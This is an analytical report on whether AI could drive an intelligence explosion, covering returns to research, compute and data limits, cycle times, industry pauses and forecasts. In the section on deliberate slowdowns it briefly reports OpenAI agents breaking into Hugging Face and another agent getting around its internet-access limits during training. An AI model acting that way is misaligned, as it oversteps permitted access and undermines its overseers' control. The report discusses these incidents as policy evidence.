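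The estimate of what AI has actually achieved starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In between, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

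4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. To meet the threshold over those 16 points, research would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

The fourfold figure is the weakest input, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on the link it represents. It comes from people's estimates of their own productivity. A METR survey of technical workers found smaller gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. These productivity gains also apply only to labour, which is one part of research effort. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour contributed a third of research effort, even a true fourfold gain would mean about 3% per point.

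Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the same link. Older data suggest that one point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running them. For acceleration to sustain itself, that share would have to be about half at the 30% figure and the whole budget at the 15% figure.

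No developer publishes that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it must have been 1% or less at the start. The report doesn't include the current figure.

The conclusion that the loop falls short also depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which software improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster since AI agents began doing so much of the coding, which would push the threshold back up. The calibration is therefore more useful for deciding what developers should measure than for judging whether acceleration is already sustaining itself.

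### Why the loop is probably getting stronger

Cunningham and colleagues expect each point on the index to matter more as AI improves. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because neither of those earlier models could do useful research work. Amdahl's law suggests the same, since automating the last tasks removes more of the remaining delay than automating the first ones.

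There is also some direct evidence. Anthropic has compared the decisions its models make during AI research with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in computing power for coding agents also suggests that it found them increasingly worth running, since it could have used the same chips for experiments.

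An average over 16 points can hide a recent change like this. In the polls of Anthropic's staff, the reported productivity gain doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and a newer internal model. If the polls were accurate and the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher, the latest step would have exceeded the threshold. The polls are very weak evidence, but the loop could become strong enough well before the average since early 2025 shows it.

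The trend could also reverse. When AI agents work on an algorithm by themselves, they often find the easy improvements quickly and then make little further progress. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the best evidence against acceleration. An agent that finds in a week what would have taken a team a year has sped up research, but the improvements that remain are the ones it found too hard.

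## Experiments, data, time and human decisions as limits

Even if returns to research (*r*) were well above 1, the software loop could fail to accelerate if AI researchers lacked something else they need. They need computing power to test their ideas, data to train on and time for the tests to finish. They also need the people who own the chips to let them continue.

### Computing power for experiments

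Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. For example, a researcher with few chips might plan each experiment so carefully that she learns as much from ten as a careless colleague learns from a hundred. Inputs are complements if neither is much use without the other, like lorries and drivers. If every good idea eventually needs a large test, a million new researchers with no new chips would spend most of their time waiting to run their tests.

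Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The table shows how much total research effort rises when a developer adds researchers but no chips, assuming the two inputs have equal weight in the standard formula.

| σ | 100 times as many researchers | 10,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times the effort | 2.00 times |
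| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) combines this formula with the growth equation behind *r*. If σ is above 1, acceleration still depends on whether *r* exceeds 1. If σ is 1, *r* must first be multiplied by labour's share of research effort, so with a share of one half, an *r* of 1.2 becomes 0.6 and progress slows. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas would get easier to find, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI.

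They estimated σ from 27 yearly records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace researchers with computing power, it will buy much more computing power per employee when wages rise relative to its price. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes.

Their second version counts how many experiments a company can run on models close in size to its largest, since small tests may reveal little about large systems. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

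The two versions give different results because one uses the price of computing and the other uses the cost of an experiment at the scale of the largest models. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies spent a growing share of their research money on it. When people buy far more of something as it gets cheaper, they are usually substituting it for something else. But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of one experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. If the price of computing halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment at the new scale costs five times as much. By this measure, the companies spent a growing share of their money on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

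The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs, although the two sources may separate research from training differently. The error would do no harm if the true ratio were constant. If the ratio changed over time, Whitfill and Wu warn, their second estimate could be badly wrong, because their assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. Their first estimate fell to 0.89, just within the range for complements, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

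The best argument against this limit is that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, a developer can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-scale test. By Whitfill and Wu's reasoning, a fixed level of skill at learning from small experiments doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, so AI would have to keep getting better at it. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already predict the results of large runs from very small ones, and think more research could plausibly improve these predictions. The best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests also used computing time more efficiently than human experts, though only on small problems with a clear score.

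Even if researchers and chips are complements, a large initial speed-up is possible. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and a weight of only a tenth on chips, unlimited researchers could raise research effort tenfold before the shortage of chips stopped any further gain.

Some models of the loop leave this question out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, examines only whether AI can replace human thinking in research, and excludes limits on computing for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could directly measure how well labour and computing power substitute for each other by randomly assigning teams different amounts of each. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

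### Gains that appear only at large scale

A developer also needs computing power to benefit from some of the algorithms its researchers find. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance.

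At small scale, the improvements the researchers tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the remaining inventions added less than another tenfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. The tested improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but together they produced only a 7.9-fold gain. An AI that collects many small improvements might gain less than the individual results suggest.

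Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as models grow. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The transformer was 29 times as efficient as the LSTM at a higher level of performance than in the first comparison, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to about 77 times at the scale of 2017. The other was a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct for 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

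Some of the apparent progress from a steady flow of inventions may therefore have come from steadily growing budgets, which increased the benefit of earlier inventions. With a fixed supply of chips, that part of the progress would stop. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Better algorithms then add nothing more until more chips arrive.

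Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for frontier models are long extrapolations. A developer that stopped buying chips today would still have enough to benefit from methods that work only at large scale. Researchers might also find methods that suit a fixed supply of chips, as university laboratories with few chips already do to some extent. The finding therefore doesn't show that returns would fall below the threshold.

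### Data that AI can make for itself

Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better at a task than they are.

In mathematics, programming and much of AI research, programs can score a model's attempts, so the model in effect makes its own training data, and a better model can make harder examples. Where feedback comes from patients, customers or voters, new data arrives only as fast as events happen outside the computer, and a single drug trial can take two years.

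Data may also have contributed more to past progress than is usually estimated. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge, the AI researcher who proposed the "hive mind" model, that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of these gains, such as those from filtering poor text out of web pages, seem to be one-time. The practice environments in which models learn by trial and error are more promising, because AI could help to build them and developers are only beginning to learn how. If Millidge is right, the software loop depends heavily on how well AI can produce such environments and other training data.

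### Narrow acceleration and spurts

AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where it can make its own data, without improving much at other work. The software loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help to find better algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, broad capabilities accelerate as well only if the following sum exceeds 1:

strength of the narrow loop + change in how much broad capability gains from better algorithms

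The second term is the percentage change in that gain for each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the narrow loop has a strength of 1.2, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. If the gain in broad capability shrinks by 0.3% each time efficiency rises by 1%, the two terms add up to 0.9. Broad capability still improves, but its growth slows while progress in algorithms speeds up.

This outcome is plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Ord adds that even unlimited effective compute might not make a system better than people at everything, because current training methods may stop working where no program can grade the answers. But narrow progress could spread to fields with little data if automated researchers found a way for models to learn from very few examples, as Forethought expects.

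The narrow loop could stall if AI improves only some parts of the training process. Suppose that training has two stages, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage 10 times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55% of the original amount, so the whole process becomes 1.8 times as efficient. At 100 times, the overall gain is 1.98, and no further improvement to that stage could take it past 2. Growth would speed up briefly, then nearly stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and least with new model designs, which take resource-intensive experiments to test.

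An experiment by METR shows that a spurt of progress can end early. It compared spending on AI agents with spending on human labour in a contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Figures from contributors to the contest implied that each 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. Their results came from a single run, and a stronger model might get further before it stalled. But if AI agents stall like this on most research problems, running more of them will do little to keep the loop going.

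A new scientific idea could restart progress after a spurt, as the transformer did for language models. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a loop can amplify its own gains for a while, then weaken as researchers exhaust one approach. A major advance would give them more to find. Whether the explosion continues could then depend on how well the AI systems doing the research can come up with such ideas, which is among the weakest parts of their research taste so far.

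### The time each cycle takes

Adding researchers can't eliminate the time that training takes. Suppose a developer spends three months on research and three months on a training run for each generation of models. Even instant research would only double the number of generations, from two a year to four.

Developers can avoid some of this delay by continuing to improve a model after its main training run, with shorter rounds of extra training or better tools. They can also shorten the run itself with more efficient algorithms. If efficiency rose eightfold, a developer could halve the length of its training run and still use four times as much effective compute. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much either approach can achieve. Ord doubts that the fastest cycles, in which an agent rewrites the program around its model within seconds, would achieve much on their own.

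*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows how cycle length limits the speed of a self-amplifying loop. If each improvement leads to one 1.5 times as large in the next cycle, and cycles take three months, the extra progress can double no faster than about every five months. Adding researchers can bring progress closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle or a stronger loop can raise the limit itself.

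Ord argues that AI capability cannot grow to infinity in finite time if each step of improvement takes at least some minimum time. Only a finite number of steps can then happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite.

Growth could still be very fast. If capability starts at 1 and each three-month cycle adds the square of its current level, it reaches 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 after the first four cycles. This is faster than exponential growth, since each cycle multiplies capability by more than the last one did, but capability remains finite after any number of cycles. The same rule would give infinite capability after three months only if improvements took effect continuously, with no delay.

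For growth to reach infinity by some date, the generation time would have to shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. If the first cycle takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into six months, and even a fixed gain per cycle would add up to infinity. If instead the second cycle takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total time grows without limit. Capability then stays finite on every date, however large the gain from each cycle.

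Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortened the cycle from human to machine speed, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. Years of progress could still fit into months, and Ord warns that AI research running at a constant ten times its old speed would bring many of the same dangers.

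Some research also has to happen in sequence. Chan and colleagues warn that the usual growth equations may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour, citing *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026), by the economist Philip Trammell. In those equations, adding researchers always speeds up progress. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers make it a thousand times faster. But if an advance takes twelve experiments that each last a week and depend on the result of the one before, it takes at least twelve weeks, however many researchers work on it. A developer could save time by guessing the likely results and running several possible next experiments at once, but that would use more chips, which may already be scarce.

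### Choosing to go slower

People can also slow the loop deliberately. According to a count cited by Cunningham and colleagues, public opposition has helped to stop $85 billion of American data-centre projects in three years. But such opposition mainly hinders paths to an intelligence explosion that need new hardware.

In 2026 two leading developers paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would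 pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after another of its agents got around limits on its internet access during training.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a broader slowdown that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. The American government was less receptive. The Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed at the end of September never to "stifle" AI.

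Chan and colleagues propose that governments develop ways to control the pace of automated research. Governments could limit how much capabilities increase within a given period, or prepare to pause particular research in data centres. Countries would also need ways to check that others were keeping to any agreement. A government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

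The pauses show that companies will sometimes stop work they are technically able to continue. They are weaker evidence that anyone would stop an intelligence explosion, because they were short and partial and followed security failures rather than a judgement that progress was too fast. METR found that Anthropic progressed at almost twice its earlier pace during a year that included the weeks of Anthropic's own pause.

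As research sped up, a company would also lose more progress by pausing. At ten times the present pace, a four-week pause would set it back by about nine months of progress at today's rate. A rival that kept going could gain that much ground, so a company would have more reason to pause if it could check that its rivals had paused too.

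## How forecasters settle on one scenario

A forecaster who accepts that an intelligence explosion could begin in several ways still has to choose one to write about. Some choose the scenario they think most likely. Others choose the one that would leave the least time to prepare, or the one they know how to model. Readers can easily mistake any of these choices for a prediction.

### Likely, urgent or easy to model

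A government could sensibly prepare first for an intelligence explosion driven by software, even if it thought one led by chip factories was more likely. An explosion led by chip factories would take years to gather speed, so governments could do some of their preparation after it began. A software explosion might leave them only months. Similarly, an office may suffer burst pipes more often than fires, but its staff practise for fires because nobody has time to make a plan once a fire has started.

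The software loop is also the easiest to model. Economists can describe it with two exponents and have rough data on both, whereas the equivalent condition for the money loop depends on several quantities that nobody has estimated. That is a good reason to study software, but it also makes the number of papers about a software explosion poor evidence that one will happen.

Chan and colleagues focus on software for two reasons: AI is rapidly getting better at AI research, and developers can use better software almost immediately. Both are reasons to expect software to come first. They don't estimate the probability of the explosion itself, and they argue for acting now because the stakes are high and time may be short. Ease of modelling also plays a part, since their estimate of how quickly progress would accelerate leaves out shortages of compute and data "for simplicity". They therefore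 chose this scenario mainly because it is urgent, and partly because they expect software to come first. Similarly, participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were, but the report still treats automated research as a possible source of major strategic surprise.

### Writing a story one step at a time

Kokotajlo and colleagues started *AI 2027* from the present, with no particular ending in mind. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the story and started over many times before they had a version they found plausible. They later added a second ending to show how events could turn out better from roughly the same premises, so likelihood guided the first ending more than the second. They say that much of the scenario is guesswork.

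Choosing the most likely next step every time doesn't always produce the most likely story. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a government leaves AI companies alone and a 40% chance that it takes them over. If it leaves them alone, three endings are equally likely, so each of those stories has a 20% chance (60% × 1/3). If it takes them over, one ending is 90% certain, so that story has a 36% chance (40% × 90%). A writer who picks the most likely option at each step will have the government leave the companies alone and miss the most likely story. Starting over many times reduces this risk, because a writer who has seen where each branch leads can reconsider the earlier choice.

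Even the likeliest story can be improbable. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening as told, the whole story has a probability of

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

A rival story that differs at exactly one step has a probability of about 0.03, so the original is four times as likely as any such rival. The original still has about a nine in ten chance of being wrong somewhere. The ten such rivals together have a probability of about 0.27, so exactly one departure from the original is more likely than none. A scenario can thus be a good guide to the general course of events even if some of its steps are wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland claimed little more than this when they published *AI 2027*. They called themselves "highly uncertain" and hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality".

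A scenario can place an event in its most likely year even though the event probably won't happen that year. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year, 2027 is the most likely single year, but there is an 80% chance that the event comes later or never. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has tens of thousands of superhuman coders by March 2027. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for a comparable milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

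### Three scenarios instead of one

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. They don't choose one or give a probability for any of them.

In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology together are not enough to accelerate progress without robots and new factories. Progress therefore begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, then accelerates until effective compute doubles within months or less.

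In the bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows. Hardware later restarts the acceleration, somewhat slowly at first.

In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting technology greatly shortens the time needed to make chips and build factories, so hardware becomes the main source of progress before software progress noticeably slows.

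Their estimates of each loop's strength seem to leave roughly a one-in-four chance of a case outside all three, in which software progress fades on its own but accelerates when combined with progress in chip technology. They also note that few people have thought strategically about the gradual and bumpy scenarios, where vastly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion. We would expect this neglect if writers choose scenarios because they are urgent or easy to model.

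In all three scenarios, Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research before chip research or chip production. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about the first step but unsure which scenario will happen.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how large this difference in confidence can be. A full software explosion requires three things:

1. AI automates AI research before the other work that could start a feedback loop. Give this a probability of 0.8.
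2. If so, the returns to research are high enough for progress to accelerate. Give this 0.5.
3. If both are true, no other limit prevents the explosion, such as a shortage of chips or a decision to stop. Give this 0.6.

The probability of all three is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The probability that research automation comes first is still 0.8. The most likely outcome, at 0.56, is that AI automates research but a full software explosion does not follow, either because the returns are too low (0.40) or because something else prevents it (0.16). In some of these cases progress slows, and in others hardware becomes the main driver. The remaining 0.20 covers cases where another path starts first or none does.

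The next table changes one number at a time.

| Number changed | Range | Chance of a full software explosion | Chance that research automation comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research automated first | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.6 to 0.95 |
| Returns high enough | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.10 to 0.38 | 0.8 |
| No other limit | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.12 to 0.36 | 0.8 |

The returns to research matter most to the chance of a full explosion. Halving any of the three numbers would halve the result, but the number for returns starts lowest and has the widest range, with a top four times the bottom, compared with three times for the other limits. A wide range is reasonable because published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of the threshold. Certainty that the returns were high enough would double the result to 0.48, while certainty that AI would automate research first would raise it only to 0.30.

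Evidence about returns does not affect the chance that research automation comes first. Suppose one forecaster multiplies probabilities of 0.85, 0.7 and 0.8, and another multiplies 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, where the first number is the chance that research automation comes first. They almost agree about how the process would begin, but the first forecaster gives a full software explosion a 48% chance and the second gives it about 10%.

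Anyone who fills in actual numbers has to avoid counting the same obstacle twice. Eth and Davidson, for example, already lowered their estimate of *r* to allow for a fixed supply of chips, so a forecaster who uses their figure and then reduces the third number for the same reason will get a result that is too low.

### What 25 researchers thought

AI researchers also seem to agree more about how an intelligence explosion would begin than about what would follow. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four others had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

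Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then becomes more autonomous and eventually does research. Field and colleagues give no single count of how many thought an intelligence explosion was possible. All but one accepted that AI might become able to improve itself autonomously, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Sixteen of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limited computing power.

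Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This doesn't show how likely they thought an explosion was, because many of them were worried that faster AI progress would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher rejected the all-or-nothing picture of an explosion and expected gradual change.

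Both groups have reasons to be biased. Company researchers have seen rapid progress firsthand and watched earlier objections fail. But people who already expect powerful AI are more likely to join these companies, and the companies benefit when investors share that expectation. Academics remember decades of failed promises about AI, and one interviewee said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

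The counts are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and most of those invited did not take part. The interviews also took place before most of the automation of 2026.

### Forecasts of different events

Published forecasts seem to disagree wildly, partly because they are about different events.

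In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark gives about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human help. He gives 30% for 2027. He argues that most AI progress comes from scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which takes little original insight. He cites an Anthropic test in which models speed up the training of a small language model. A person needs four to eight hours to make the training four times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. But the test has a clear score, and Clark concedes that AI has not yet shown the creativity that research may require. He is a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, so his view is not independent of either.

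Clark's event is about automation, which could happen without much acceleration. A model might train its successor alone but take as long as people do. Clark expects uncreative AI to keep improving itself, but more slowly than AI that has new ideas.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 was mid-2028, and in August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly.

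In the summer of 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting. They asked how likely AI progress was to accelerate so much that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

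Both groups then considered a world where AI outperforms people on open-ended, month-long research projects. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18%, but the experts' figure hardly moved, at 20.5%. The experts put the probability of acceleration above 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. This fits Amdahl's law, but eight people are too few to support a strong conclusion. The event they were forecasting, six years of progress in two, is also milder than an intelligence explosion.

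The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the broadest forecast, based on an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. AI could automate AI research long before it met this standard in law, teaching and management.

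| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | A leading model can train its successor without human help | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | A leading company would rather lose all its software engineers than AI coding | Kokotajlo's median in early 2026: mid-2028 |
| METR | Six years of growth in effective compute within two years, before 2029 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
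| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median year 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

These forecasts are compatible. Someone could expect AI to train its own successor in 2028, progress to speed up only modestly, and AGI, as the survey defines it, to arrive in 2050.

Expert panels have also underestimated how fast test scores would rise. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is some reason to expect automation sooner than the panels do. But scores on programming problems are weak evidence about the returns to research, which matter more to whether an explosion follows.

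### Observations that should change the choice

An observation helps forecasters decide between scenarios only if it is more likely under one than under the others. Record spending on chips, for example, would fit almost all of them. The observations below would be more useful, although each has at least one other possible explanation.

| Observation | What it favours | Another possible explanation |
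|---|---|---|
| A small group with few chips builds a system that overtakes the leading models | A new algorithm or a single self-improving system | The group trained its system on the output of a leading model |
| A developer's progress keeps accelerating with a constant supply of chips | The software loop | A one-time gain from automation, or better data |
| Progress speeds up when new chips arrive and slows during shortages | The chip loops or the money loop | A software loop that is short of chips for experiments |
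| Models improve most at the jobs where customers use them most | Learning on the job | Developers concentrate on the work that pays best |
| AI invents a new training method and shows that it works at large scale | Weaker limits on the software loop | People chose the problem, or picked one success from many failures |

In the worked example, a full software explosion has a probability of 0.24. Suppose forecasters then see several doublings of algorithmic efficiency on a constant supply of chips, each taking less time than the one before. If this pattern has a 60% chance of appearing in a world with a full software explosion and a 10% chance in any other, seeing it would raise the probability of that explosion to about 0.65. Seeing only one fast doubling would raise the probability much less, because a one-time gain from automation could also produce a single fast doubling.

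Developers rarely keep their chip supply constant, so the test will usually be less conclusive. Observers can instead check whether progress is accelerating while compute grows no faster than before, as METR did at Anthropic. A sudden chip shortage would also provide evidence, because a strong software loop should continue for a while without new chips.

Some of the interviewed researchers proposed more specific signs. One wanted to see AI suggest a new way to train a model after its main training run, then show that it works on a 30-billion-parameter model. Another would take an explosion more seriously if models became better at judging research ideas in areas whose papers they had not trained on.

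Outsiders may not see the most useful evidence in time. Of the 20 interviewees who took a clear position, half expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that companies report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, and that outside evaluators test new systems before internal use.

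A missed deadline would be easier to notice. If no leading model can train its own successor by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that current methods have a fundamental weakness and that people will have to invent something new.
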